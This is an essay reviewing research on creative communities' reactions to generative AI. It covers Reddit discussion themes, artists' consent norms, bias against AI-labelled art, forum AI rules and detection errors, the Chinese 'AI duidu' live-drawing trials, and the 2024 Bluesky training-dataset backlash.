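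About 55 to 60% of the 112,735 conversations about AI were practical discussions of tools, in which members asked how to install models, word prompts and repair distorted hands. Ethics, which covered jobs, copyright, bias, privacy and misuse, usually made up 4% to 7%. Its share rose from 4.3% to 8.3% around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the number of ethics conversations rose from 70 in October to 276 in December. Lensa, an app that sold AI-generated portraits, went viral at about the same time and set off arguments about originality and credit, so ChatGPT probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

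In 2023 Reddit began charging outside apps for access to its data, and many users protested. The dispute was about who profits from users' posts, yet conversations about ethics fell 52%, from 411 in April to 196 in June, while conversations about tools fell 35%. Liu and colleagues link the fall to lower engagement during the protests. People who protest by staying away don't post, so post counts can miss opposition when it is strongest.

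These results are evidence against the idea that creative communities are uniformly hostile to AI. Most people who started a conversation about AI wanted help using it. Conversations in the ethics theme did not necessarily express opposition either. Of the 93 ethics conversations in the hand-read sample, 36 concerned AI's effects on employment, creative work and education, and only 8 concerned copyright. Another 17 were about misuse and safety, and some of those came from people annoyed that safety filters were spoiling their results. One member wanted help answering the claim that AI steals artists' jobs.

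The choice of subreddits partly explains this. People who hate image generators have little reason to post on r/StableDiffusion. Practical questions averaged 59.3% of AI conversations in forums devoted to AI tools, compared with 43.2% in general creative forums such as r/DigitalArt and r/ArtistLounge. The overall figure is close to the one for tool forums, which suggests that most of the conversations came from those forums. The lower figure is a better guide to what illustrators talk about. Practical questions were still the largest theme in the general forums, but moderation affects that result too. Some art subreddits remove AI images, and some forbid members to debate whether AI art is art, so the argument moves elsewhere.

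Giving each conversation a single theme also hides arguments in the replies. If someone posts a generated landscape and forty people argue about theft underneath it, the conversation may well count as sharing AI output. In a cruder analysis, Liu and colleagues grouped 1.55 million comments by shared words. About 9.1% of comments fell under copyright, fair use and artists' rights, and 8.7% under the AI industry, hype and effects on jobs. The closest themes among posts were industry news, at 1.6%, and ethical reflections, at 1.5%. People on creative subreddits seem to have asked practical questions in posts and argued about AI in the comments.

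Events mainly increase the number of posts in forums that exist to argue about AI. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied 21 subreddits devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI. In March 2025, OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, and users filled social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. This brought 141% more posts to the 21 subreddits, but the share of posts that were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion, stayed between 28.4% and 32.1% from February to April.

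### Norms that were there before AI

Most creative communities had rules about copying long before image generators existed, and members applied those rules to the new systems. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* shows how, using interviews of about an hour each that Jordan Taylor and colleagues held with 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024. Nine disliked generative AI, four were neutral and two liked it. Only one made a living mainly from art, and five others sold some work, for instance at fan conventions. For most of them, lost income can't be the main reason for disliking AI.

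One fan artist compared scraping to tracing, which means copying another artist's drawing without permission or credit. Fan communities treat tracing as a serious offence, but they don't object to drawing over a "base", a template that someone posts for others to use. The physical act is much the same, but only the artist who posts a base expects others to copy it. The fan artist therefore thought a model trained on work used with its makers' consent would be more ethical than one trained on stolen data. Fan communities already had rules about consent for copying drawings by hand, so members could judge AI quickly without knowing much about how it worked.

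Five of the 15 interviewees made art to give away, including pottery and crochet for friends, and several valued the relationships they built by making things for people more than the finished objects. They felt that developers took the objects and ignored the people. One interviewee complained that nobody had consulted artists or taken proper care of them. A fan-fiction writer felt guilty after once asking a chatbot to explain a technical concept, and described it as almost a betrayal of how much she valued the work of writers and artists.

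The interviewees' economic worries were mostly about other people. Those who earned nothing from art still objected to managers replacing illustrators, and some were comfortable with people using AI privately but not with people profiting from it. One said that nobody would fear replacement if artists didn't have to live off their art. Taylor and colleagues interpret these views through the queer theorist José Esteban Muñoz, who saw art as a way for communities to imagine other ways of living. This encourages them to see political resistance in choices that may sometimes be plain distaste. The artists' comparison with tracing can be understood without Muñoz's theory.

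The same pattern appears in paid commissions. Shen and colleagues cite research suggesting that commission communities inherited customs from gift-giving fan cultures, and that artists often present their fee as payment for labour and materials rather than as profit. So a client who discovers undisclosed AI use feels cheated of the labour, even if the picture is good. Clients in the Chinese community they studied also worried that artists might feed their character designs into a model without asking.

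Older norms can permit uses of AI as well as forbid them. The *FicSim* researchers wrote to each fan author individually, although Archive of Our Own already allows academics to collect information about stories. They explained the project, let authors withdraw and promised not to train models on the stories. Enough authors agreed for the researchers to publish the dataset. It leaves out the authors who refused, so it doesn't show how common agreement was. But some fan writers plainly object more to how developers took their work than to computers using it at all.

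### Knowing that AI made it

Norms about who made a work also affect how good people think it is. *Where does the bias begin?* reports an experiment in which 65 people saw pairs of paintings and were told that a person had made one of each pair and AI the other. AI had actually made them all. Each painting carried the human label for some viewers and the AI label for others, so differences in quality could not affect the result. Viewers liked the paintings less under the AI label. *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence* reports a similar experiment with separate groups of viewers. Average impressions were 5.12 when viewers believed that people had made the artworks and 4.47 when they believed that AI had, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations.

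De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled the results of earlier experiments and found that labelling a work as AI-made slightly reduced viewers' liking and emotional response, and moderately reduced how much meaning and skill they saw in it. Viewers also judged colour and brightness slightly less favourably. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reported that the effect was stronger among older people and in online studies, and that it nearly disappeared in some settings. De Rooij also warned that many experiments probably exaggerate the reaction because they present AI as an independent artist, which is rarely how artists use it.

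The same effect occurs with writing. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave 556 people passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions generated by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped. Readers' judgements shifted 13.7 percentage points in favour of whatever they believed a human had written. The judgements of 13 AI models given the same task shifted 34.3 points, presumably because the models had learned the preference from people.

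When pictures are unlabelled, people's opinions of AI art poorly predict which ones they choose. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI, and were asked to name a favourite. Among those with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite, compared with 60% of those with the most positive opinion. In every opinion group, between a third and two fifths chose an AI-generated favourite that they believed a person had made. The participants were readers of a blog, and probably few were professional artists.

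A preference for work labelled as human-made isn't necessarily prejudice, because a label carries information about effort, which many people care about. One of Taylor and colleagues' interviewees imagined admiring a photorealistic image online, captioned first as a photograph and then as an acrylic painting. The same image would amaze him with the second caption. The experiments suggest that ordinary viewers with no income at stake share a mild form of artists' preference for human work, but the effects are too small to explain why so many artists feel so strongly.

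### Approval and ridicule from peers

For the strong feelings, one has to look at what artists say to each other. Fullwood, Stefanova and Talbot (2026), in *Rage against machine learning*, analysed 363 posts from an anti-AI forum on a popular social media platform. Its members were artists at various stages of their careers. The posts fell into seven themes:

- education and information sharing;
- the impact of AI on artists;
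- its impact on society;
- the belief that AI-generated content isn't "real" art;
- shaming or mocking people who use or defend AI;
- mocking AI-generated content;
- defiance and resistance.

Mockery of AI users and defenders was the most common theme, and it drew the second-highest frequency of laughing reactions. Readers can leave a laugh with one click, and it shows the poster that the group approves. Posts about societal issues such as misinformation and environmental damage were the next most common, and they drew many comments, along with anger, sadness and shock.

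Fullwood and colleagues suggest that social identity theory may explain the mockery. The psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner, who developed the theory in Britain in the 1970s, argued that people get part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, and so want those groups to compare well with others. In Tajfel's best-known experiments, schoolboys divided money between anonymous boys whom the experimenters had sorted into two groups on trivial grounds. The boys favoured their own group, and often gave it less money than they could have if that put it further ahead of the other group.

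Tajfel and Turner also wrote that people whose group's standing is under threat may leave the group, compete with the rival group, or change what the two groups are compared on. Mocking AI users is one way artists compete with them. Artists also often change the comparison. A generated picture can match a drawn one for polish, so they compare the struggle behind the two instead. "Real art always carries traces of the artist's struggle," a Chinese painter said in 2022 in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*.

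If the theory is right, both sides should attack each other, whatever their grievances. The subreddits that Zhang and colleagues studied mostly fit this prediction. The researchers identified toxic posts with a language model that they had checked against human judgements of 766 posts. They labelled 30.0% of posts in these subreddits toxic, compared with 4.4% in four general forums about AI. The rate was 35.6% in pro-AI forums and 29.1% in anti-AI ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Among toxic posts, 67.2% of those in pro-AI forums attacked AI's opponents, and 46.5% of those in anti-AI forums attacked its supporters. Most people who enjoy making AI images have not lost work to them, so lost work is a poor explanation of their hostility, although some were reacting to abuse they had received.

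Taken separately, these percentages make the forums seem more toxic than they were. Multiplying them shows that about 13.5% of posts in anti-AI forums were toxic attacks on AI's supporters. The equivalent figure for pro-AI forums is about 24%. The forum Fullwood and colleagues studied may have been more hostile than the ones Zhang and colleagues studied, but the methods also differ. Zhang and colleagues ignored images and excluded posts with no body text, so they would have missed many memes.

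The theory fits less well elsewhere. The attacks on AI's supporters came mainly from the three largest anti-AI subreddits, two of which are about art and artists. Attacks in several smaller ones mostly targeted AI systems and companies. In r/clankers, named after a slang insult for robots, 84.1% of toxic posts attacked AI systems. Concern about misinformation or the environment, the second most common theme in Fullwood and colleagues' forum, isn't obviously about a rival group. People join an anti-AI forum because they already oppose AI, so a strong group identity there doesn't show that the group created the opinion.

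The theory's main limit is that it doesn't predict which opinion a group will settle on. Peers can push artists towards AI as well as away from it. Within two years of turning against generated images, many of the Chinese painters had followed their colleagues into the "reluctant adoption" described in the study. Peer influence helps explain why artists in one network agree, but other factors, such as a rule against tracing or an employer's demands, must explain which opinion they share.

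### Hiding and leaving

A norm has settled when people stop arguing against it in public, so this step is hard to observe. The best evidence is the difference between people's public and private positions. In the Chinese commission community, artists have to oppose AI publicly, although members don't agree on what counts as using it. Taylor and colleagues' interviewees described AI use as heavily stigmatised. One of them, a science-fiction writer, would never use AI for her stories but had used it to edit pitch letters and synopses for competitions. In the survey by Lovato and colleagues, more than a fifth of American artists thought AI art was both a threat and a positive development, an opinion that would probably be unwelcome in an anti-AI forum.

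Some people who disagree seem to go elsewhere. The subreddit r/DefendingAIArt had 31,936 posts between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 17,966 on r/ArtistHate, a forum on the artists' side. People who like AI art may have left artists' forums to set up their own, but many members of r/DefendingAIArt may never have belonged to an artists' forum. Across all 25 subreddits in Zhang and colleagues' study, including the general ones, 73.3% of authors posted only once. Some may have left after meeting hostility, and others may just have had one thing to say.

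When artists who disagree hide their views or leave, a forum looks more unanimous than the community around it. A researcher who reads an art forum in 2026 sees the posts of those who stayed and were willing to speak. Newcomers see the same posts and may conclude that every serious artist agrees, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about their own doubts.

### The case that artists are reacting to real losses

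The simplest rival explanation is that artists dislike AI because it is taking their work. On this view, peers influence one another more by sharing information than by applying pressure. An illustrator who reads that five colleagues have lost clients to image generators has learned something true about her own prospects, and her opinion should change. Good evidence supports this view. Nearly half of the British illustrators who answered their association's 2026 survey had lost work, and 80% of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey believed they compete with generative AI.

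The reasons people give for their views on AI also seem to depend on how they earn a living. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024) reports a survey of 137 professional fiction writers and analyses the written answers of those who were queer or disabled. The central theme was insecure work, which AI made worse. The artists Taylor and colleagues studied were also queer, but most of them didn't depend on art for a living, and they talked more about consent and relationships. The two studies differ in method and art form, so the comparison is only suggestive.

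The difference between the explanations matters because compensation and licensing might reduce opposition that comes from lost income or missing consent, but would do little about contempt for people who use AI. Under either explanation, artists would likely be angry and mostly agree with one another, so their agreement doesn't show which one is right.

A better test is whether opposition to AI rises with a person's own losses. Existing evidence goes somewhat against a simple version of this explanation. Among the Chinese painters, hobbyists were more worried than professionals in 2025 that AI would reduce demand for art (nearly 4 out of 10, compared with about 2.5), even though professionals had more income at risk. Translators in Britain lost work more often than illustrators but still used AI more. However, the Chinese comparison includes only a handful of people, and the professionals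 may have worried less because the tools were helping them.

Opinions should also change if the grievance goes away. One of the character artists interviewed by Sun and colleagues said she wouldn't change her mind about AI images until the questions about authorship were resolved, which implies that she might change it afterwards. A fan artist in Taylor and colleagues' study thought consent would make AI a lot more ethical, but still worried that people would use the models to make derogatory pictures. Researchers could test this by describing an image generator to artists and varying at random whether its developer had licensed and paid for the training pictures. If group loyalty matters most, artists should despise the generator's users in both cases.

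It would also help to track when artists' opinions change. A study could recruit illustrators at random from a professional association's membership, then ask them every year about lost commissions, the forums they read and their opinion of AI. If their opinions harden after they lose a client, that supports the loss explanation. Peer influence is probably the stronger cause if their opinions harden after they join an anti-AI forum, with no change in income. The five-year Chinese study comes closest to this design, but it is far too small to settle the question.

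On present evidence, artists seem to object to generative AI mostly because of real losses and long-standing rules about consent. Group identity better explains why so much of the discussion in anti-AI forums is about people who use AI, including hobbyists who would never have paid for a commission.

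## How communities turn opposition into rules and penalties

Many artists despise colleagues who use AI. For that contempt to lead to a removed picture or a lost commission, somebody has to decide what counts as an offence, work out who has committed it and impose a penalty. On Reddit, volunteer moderators do this, because the company lets each subreddit set its own AI policy. Elsewhere, art directors, convention organisers or a crowd of voters do it.

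### From a complaint to a written rule

*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) draws on interviews with 15 Reddit moderators, recruited because their forums restricted AI-generated content. The restrictions often followed complaints or arguments among members. On r/Zelda, a forum about the video game series, arguments over AI art filled the comment sections, and moderators saw members attack some people for using AI and others for "gatekeeping art". On r/museum, users complained politely. Moderators then discussed with members what the forum should allow, wrote the outcome into the rules and began to enforce it.

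Moderators have to decide what they object to before they can write a rule, and their objections differ. One moderator of a creative subreddit felt a duty to support artists whose work developers had used without credit or payment. On r/itookapicture, a photography forum, generated images are off-topic for the same reason that hand-made composites are. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts said that people come there to practise writing, and that feeding a prompt to ChatGPT doesn't give them practice. Members argued that banning ChatGPT was like banning a spellchecker, but the forum banned it anyway. r/changemyview is less strict, and one of its moderators would accept a post polished by ChatGPT if the words were sufficiently the writer's own.

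### How common the rules are

Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *AI Rules?*, counted rules about AI across Reddit. They collected the descriptions and published rules of more than 300,000 public subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024, and used a language model to label which subreddits had a rule about AI. An early version of the model's instructions led it to count bans on bots as bans on AI. The researchers compared its labels with their own and revised the instructions until the two sets agreed almost perfectly.

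Among the 227,737 English-language subreddits in both the 2023 and 2024 collections, the share with an AI rule rose from 0.6% to 1.2%. Most subreddits are small, and about two thirds have no written rules. Among the largest 1%, the share with an AI rule rose from 8.4% to 17.1%.

Art forums made up 13% of the subreddits with AI rules and only 2.4% of those whose rules did not mention AI. These shares imply that only about one in five art subreddits with any written rules had one about AI, even after two years of argument. The count ends in November 2024, when the number of rules was growing quickly, so the share is probably higher now.

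Celebrity forums were also especially likely to have AI rules, but about 77% of those rules concerned fake pictures, and moderators often listed AI next to Photoshop and low-resolution images. A ban on fake pictures doesn't mean that a forum sides with illustrators in the dispute about training data.

Lloyd and colleagues also classified the wording of 4,458 individual rules, some of which fell into several categories. About 55% banned AI content outright, 24% banned it with exceptions, and 18% required people to disclose it. The exceptions can be very specific. For example, one forum accepts salsa recipes written by AI if the poster makes the salsa and photographs it.

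Moderators' stated reasons had little to do with scraping. About 13% of the rules mentioned low quality, 12% inauthenticity and 11% low effort, while only 3% gave an ethical reason. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that practical concerns about content lie behind most rules. That is plausible, but rules are short and many give no reason. A moderator angry about scraping may still write "no low-effort AI posts" because that wording starts fewer arguments.

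A rule is also weaker evidence of a community's opinion than it seems, because moderators tend to write one after members have clashed. A small forum where everybody dislikes AI may never need a rule. Forums for emotional support rarely had AI rules, and Lloyd and colleagues suspect this is because their members already agreed with one another.

The rules of the 80 creative subreddits that Liu and colleagues studied range from protecting AI users to banning AI work. On r/aiArt, members may not question whether a picture was made with AI. r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated pictures, and r/midjourney accepts only pictures from Midjourney. Other subreddits remove anything made even partly with AI and may ban the poster permanently. Some fall in between and allow, for example, one AI picture per person per week. r/painting and r/drawing don't explicitly ban AI pictures, but they forbid questions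 such as "What style is this?" because members often suspect that the people asking are collecting training data.

### Why innocent artists come under suspicion

Moderators can easily enforce a ban on AI against people who admit to using it, but otherwise they have to detect it. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) describes how moderators on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, combined detection software with their own judgement and could suspend offenders or ban them permanently. In art communities, members do much of the detection by eye, counting fingers and looking for jewellery that melts into skin or light that falls from two directions.

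People are often wrong about whether an image was made by AI. Shen and colleagues cite a test on pictures from leading image generators in which people misjudged 38.7% of the images, while the best detection software misjudged 13%. Both figures date from 2023, and image generators have improved since.

Groups do somewhat better than individuals. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, a subreddit where people post a picture or video whose origin they know and challenge others to guess it. A bot summarises the comments after 12 hours and then publishes the answer. On 285 such posts, the crowd was right 72% of the time. It missed 24 of the 119 AI-generated items and wrongly called 55 of the 166 real ones AI. The odds of mistaking a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. Only about 4% of the comments that gave reasons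 mentioned checking where the item came from, although that is much better evidence than a visual flaw such as an odd-looking hand.

These error rates matter more when most pictures are human-made. Suppose forum members judge 1,000 pictures, 100 of which are AI-generated. The table uses the r/RealOrAI crowd's separate error rates for human-made and AI-generated pictures, and assumes that individuals and software each make mistakes equally often on both.

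| Who judges | AI pictures caught, of 100 | Human-made pictures wrongly flagged, of 900 | Share of flagged pictures made by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 61 | 348 | 85% |
| The r/RealOrAI crowd | 80 | 298 | 79% |
| The best detection software | 87 | 117 | 57% |

The figures in the last column would be worse if fewer than one in ten pictures were AI-generated. The crowd's figures probably overstate the problem, since people post difficult cases to r/RealOrAI. Members of an art forum may also accuse someone only when they feel sure, but Elmas cites research on deepfaked faces in which people's confidence poorly predicted whether they were right.

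Accusations of AI use can also come quickly. Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, analysed 57 art subreddits up to the end of 2023. About a fifth of the posts that drew an accusation drew it within an hour. Popular posts seemed to attract more suspicion, probably because more people saw them.

### The AI duidu

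The Chinese commission community that Shen and colleagues studied has developed its own four-stage trial for these disputes, called the AI duidu (对赌, a bet).

1. **Public challenge.** A client or another member publishes the suspect picture and lists the clues. One post pointed to a necklace that broke off and to ornaments that the artist had redrawn instead of copying. Either side can then propose a bet, and accused artists often do.
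2. **Agreed stake.** The two sides negotiate terms and usually each give money to an intermediary, commonly two or three times the artist's price for a commission. Some bet a public apology instead.
3. **Live drawing.** The artist draws a new picture on a livestream. The accuser usually chooses a subject close to the disputed picture and often reveals it only after the stream has begun, so the artist has no time to prepare an AI image. A second camera may film the artist's hands and desk. Two hours is normal, though some streams have lasted overnight.
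4. **Community vote.** Certified artists and clients who can prove that they have bought commissions compare the two pictures and vote on whether AI made the disputed one. The intermediary announces the result and pays the winner.

In the first versions, suspected artists drew in public with no money at stake. Members later added money to discourage artists from disappearing and to compensate those wrongly accused. Neither side trusted the other to hold the money, so they then brought in intermediaries.

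Shen and colleagues interviewed 17 people, of whom 11 had been accusers, five intermediaries and three accused artists, with some having played two roles. The interviewees reported 20 cases, though some may be the same case. Accusers won ten, eight ended without a verdict, and two were still in progress. None ended with the artist cleared. In one case, 252 of 287 voters decided that the artist had used AI.

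One interviewee thought accusers win because people seldom challenge artists whose work has no visible problems. That may be true, but voters have also read the accusation before they vote, and most interviewees had been accusers or intermediaries. The figures cannot show how many of the ten losing artists had used AI.

A live drawing can't settle that question either, because it tests whether the artist *could* have made the earlier picture, not whether she *did*. The test works best on people who plainly lack the skill, but a skilled artist who used AI to save time can pass. Interviewees also knew of ways to cheat, such as hiring a stand-in or keeping a reference picture out of view. Honest artists can fail too. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked her. She said she was "somewhat unsatisfied" with the result, which was a poor guide to her usual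 standard. Others avoided ordinary corrections on camera for fear that a redrawn line would look suspicious.

Refusing is also risky, because many members treat it as a confession, although one accuser pointed out that plenty of artists are just shy. People who don't know the community's customs do worst. One accused artist told the researchers that she had expected to win by finishing a drawing by hand, and learned only after losing that the voters were judging something else. Intermediaries have no formal qualifications, and one stole the money.

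The penalties are mostly social. Those who lose face public warnings and blacklisting, and other members may report them in large numbers until a platform withdraws their certification. A determined cheat can open a new account, but an artist with an established name has much more to lose. One accused artist reported the abuse to the police, who opened an administrative case for insult. Most interviewees still thought the practice worthwhile, mainly as a deterrent, and one called it "a filter".

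### Blacklists, convention bans and recordings

In the trades that Jiang and colleagues surveyed, the penalty usually comes from whoever controls the work. The fear of blacklisting by art directors is one example. Another artist reported that publishing clients strictly enforced their bans on AI, while advertising clients were more relaxed. A digital artist said that most conventions ban AI in their artist alleys, where artists sell from tables. These are artists' own accounts, so they don't show how often organisers check or what happens to exhibitors they catch.

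Employers may instead push artists to use AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) describes artists under pressure to use AI to survive in companies and to avoid it to keep their credibility. An illustrator who uses AI because her manager tells her to may lose standing with the people who would commission her if she left the company.

Some artists now take precautions against false accusations of using AI. One of Jiang and colleagues' respondents, who doesn't use AI, had seen this happen to others and started recording their process for most pieces as proof. A participant in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* had friends who made time-lapse videos of their fan art, or drew in a more distinctive style so that nobody would mistake it for AI. But accusers also treat a sudden change of style as a sign of AI use, and Shen and colleagues worry that this will discourage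 artists from experimenting.

Recordings are also becoming less useful as evidence. The Chinese interviewees believed that AI could now fake a drawing process, which is partly why they wanted to watch artists draw live. One artist published a video to clear himself, but it made matters worse because it began with finished line work and showed no rough draft.

### Whether communities should police themselves

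There are good arguments for letting communities make their own rules. Clients who pay for a person's work need some protection from deception, and commission platforms haven't provided enough. Interviewees said that the Chinese site Mihuashi checked a finished picture and a few images of work in progress, and that a prominent artist in its featured ranking was later accused of using AI. Membership is also voluntary, so people who like making AI pictures can go to r/aiArt.

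Human artists may need some protection from the volume of AI pictures, and a forum that bans those pictures keeps its members' attention for human artists. Matatov and colleagues cite Wei and Tyson's study of Pixiv, a Japanese art site that requires artists to label AI work. After AI pictures arrived there, the number of new artworks rose by 50% without a matching rise in views or comments, and the number of new creators of human-made work fell by 4.3%.

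A ban can help even when moderators can't detect violations reliably, because honest members know what the forum expects. It may also calm arguments. Among comments that accused someone of using AI, the negative share rose from 28% to 51% during 2023 in art subreddits with no AI rule, but only from 39% to 42% in those with a ban. Perhaps members of forums with a ban can report a picture instead of arguing about it. The two groups of forums differ in other ways, though, so this is only weak evidence that bans calm arguments.

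The harms affect fewer people, but some are severe. AI users face public call-outs and insults. Some of the queer artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* learned what was acceptable by seeing others criticised, such as a YouTuber whose viewers objected to AI visual effects. Blanket bans also prohibit uses that many opponents of AI would tolerate. A moderator of r/AskHistorians gave the example of an expert who writes an answer in German and has ChatGPT translate it. Artists falsely accused of using AI are harmed too, and Shen and colleagues found few ways for them to recover their reputations.

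How well a community can justify enforcing its own rules depends largely on the size of the penalty. A moderator who suspects that a picture is AI-generated has enough evidence to take it down, since a mistake removes only one post. The same suspicion is far from enough to justify telling the artist's clients that she is a fraud. A forum could ask privately for layered files or sketches before anyone makes an accusation, and could punish members who publicly accuse others without such evidence. Some cheats would still go undetected, as some do even when artists livestream their work.

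Even private checks have critics. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* warns that compulsory verification can become a form of surveillance, and argues that artists should be able to refuse it. This objection is much stronger for a hobbyist who gives her drawings away than for an artist who sells work as "hand-drawn", since a buyer may reasonably check that claim.

### What bans do to later research

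A forum already looks more unanimous than the community around it because some people hide their views and others leave, and bans increase both. Matatov and colleagues compared 24 art subreddits that banned AI images with 33 whose rules did not mention them. Among newcomers whose first picture was openly AI-generated, 8.6% were still posting at least a month later in the subreddits with bans, compared with 17.8% in the others. Among newcomers in general, the shares were 23.5% and 18.7%.

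A ban can greatly change a forum's make-up. Suppose 100 newcomers join a forum with a ban and another 100 join one without, and 25 in each group start by posting an AI picture. A month later, about 20 newcomers remain in the forum with the ban, 2 of them AI users, and about 18 remain in the other, 4 or 5 of them AI users. The share of AI users has fallen from 25% to 11% in the first forum but only to 24% in the second. A researcher who reads only the posts at that point could easily conclude that the first forum attracts people who dislike AI.

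The bans may not have caused the whole difference. Forums that adopted bans may already have been less friendly to AI users, and some of the 24 probably introduced theirs partway through the period. Not everyone who posts an AI picture has a favourable opinion of AI, either.

People who stay may also stop disclosing that they use AI. Posts openly presented as AI-generated peaked in August 2022 and then declined, while accusations of AI use remained common for longer. Members may have lost interest in AI pictures or stopped labelling them. It's impossible to tell which from the text alone, because disclosures would decline in either case.

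Rules against *discussing* AI distort the evidence in a different way. When moderators ban debate over whether AI art is art, they remove attacks on AI as well as defences of it. A forum whose members fought so bitterly that moderators banned the subject can look as if nobody there cares about it. r/aiArt's ban on questioning whether AI made a picture similarly distorts a study of its members, because critics can say less there.

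Researchers can correct for some of this by recording when each rule took effect and comparing posts from before and after, as Matatov and colleagues recommend. They can also survey members confidentially, which would let people who quietly use AI admit it without risking a ban.

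## Opposition to AI on Bluesky and Mastodon

On Bluesky and Mastodon, two decentralised platforms that grew quickly after Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in 2022, users decide individually or server by server whom to exclude. Nobody can ban AI pictures across either platform, as moderators can within a subreddit. Users of both networks have a reputation for hating AI, yet Bluesky makes it unusually easy for AI developers to copy users' posts.

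### How the two networks work

Mastodon consists of thousands of independently run servers. A user joins one of them, and its administrator hosts the posts, sets the rules and can remove accounts. The servers exchange posts through an open protocol called ActivityPub, so a painter on one server can follow a novelist on another. An administrator who objects to another server's behavior can block it.

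Bluesky uses a different open protocol, AT Protocol, which divides the work by function. Each account has a repository, a public record of its posts, likes, follows and blocks, stored on a data server. Users can move their repository to another server and keep their followers. A relay combines updates from all the data servers into a single live stream, the "firehose", which anyone can read. Volunteers write programs that select posts from the firehose, such as every new watercolour, and offer them as a feed. Others attach labels such as "nsfw" to posts, and each user chooses whether to hide posts with a given label. Users can also publish lists of accounts, and subscribers can mute or block everyone on a list at once.

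Most people use less of this freedom than they could. Balduf, Tyson and colleagues (2024), in *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*, found that the vast majority of users had kept a username under the company's domain, and the company ran the default relay and data servers. However, people outside the company eagerly built feeds, and there were more than 40,000 by May 2024.

Bluesky's design gives an artist control over what she sees, who can reply to her and where her account is hosted, but almost none over copying. Strangers can save every picture she posts from the same stream that volunteers use to build feeds, and they keep their copies if she later deletes the originals. Balduf and colleagues showed how easy this is by downloading the repositories of 5.5 million accounts, nearly every active one, in ten days. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* points out that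 Mastodon is harder to copy because a collector would have to go through thousands of servers with no central access point.

### The dataset of one million posts

On 15 November 2024, X began applying terms that let it train AI on users' posts. Bluesky stated the same day that it had "no intention" of doing so. Digital Trends noted that this wording left the company room to change its mind. The statement also covered only Bluesky itself, and on an open network others hold the posts too.

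Eleven days later Daniel van Strien, a machine-learning librarian at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, uploaded a dataset of one million public posts he had collected from the firehose. It recorded who had written each post and when. Its description suggested using it to train and test language models, study how people post, and research moderation, but ruled out using it to build bots, fake content or extract personal information. He announced the dataset on Bluesky, and the news site 404 Media reported on it that evening.

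Hundreds of people replied to van Strien, outraged that he had not asked them before collecting their posts. In *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, Yan, who sides mostly with van Strien, records accusations of theft, calls for legal action and death threats. Van Strien deleted the dataset within 12 hours. According to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024), he apologised on 27 November, writing that he had wanted to support tools for the platform but had "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection". Bluesky compared its posts to ordinary websites, which can't always stop outside companies from copying them, and said it was looking for a way for users to state whether they consented.

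Similar datasets appeared almost at once. Another developer published two million posts within a day, saying the aim was for people to have fun. Bluesky suspended that developer's account and then restored it. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* describes datasets of eight million and 298 million posts, and at least six more. The publisher of the largest advised anyone who might object not to post. The protest led to the removal of one of the smallest datasets, whose publisher was willing to apologise, but it also prompted others who were unapologetic to publish several larger ones.

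The users complained mainly about consent. Some said they never wanted their work in a training set, and one pointed out that many artists had joined Bluesky to get away from scraping. Yan looked through the critics' profiles and found at least a dozen writers, artists and musicians, some with "No AI" in their biographies. A second group posted adult material, and Yan supposes they worried that strangers would keep it after they deleted it. The two groups together made up only 10% to 20% of the critics. Most of the others had profiles about everyday life, so the anger extended well beyond people who visibly make art for a living.

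AI researchers replied that the posts were public and that reading an open stream isn't scraping. They thought van Strien had behaved better than most collectors, who tell nobody, and that datasets like his help people study moderation and fight spam. Several were upset that a crowd had gone after one person. They also said, correctly, that a million posts is a trivial amount for training a language model. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) logged about a billion posts in roughly 165 days, and at that rate van Strien's dataset held about four hours of the network's output.

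The point about size doesn't answer the complaint, since someone who minds not being asked will mind it for a single post. A stronger challenge to the critics is that they objected to this dataset in particular, although another team of researchers had published 235 million Bluesky posts about six months earlier. But that team had anonymised the posts and explained how people could have theirs excluded, and it was studying the spread of false information. Van Strien's dataset identified the people who wrote the posts, came from an employee of an AI company and was offered for training models. Fan communities' rules on tracing rest on much the same distinction.

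The legal position was unclear. Neil Brown, a British internet lawyer, told 404 Media that European data protection law does not automatically apply to everyone who handles Europeans' data. He also rejected the idea that anyone may freely use data that people post publicly.

### Stating a preference

In March 2025, Bluesky responded to the consent problem with a proposal called User Intents for Data Reuse. Users could allow, refuse or state no preference on each of four uses of their public data: generative AI, bulk datasets, archiving, and "bridging", or carrying posts to networks that use other protocols. According to *Fediverse Report*, a newsletter on decentralised networks, the choice would apply across every app built on the AT Protocol. The default would be "undefined", and whoever wanted the data would decide how to treat users who had stated no preference.

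That default avoids a choice between opt-in and opt-out, but it probably amounts to opt-out in practice. Most people never change a default setting, and a company collecting training data has an incentive to treat an unchanged setting as permission.

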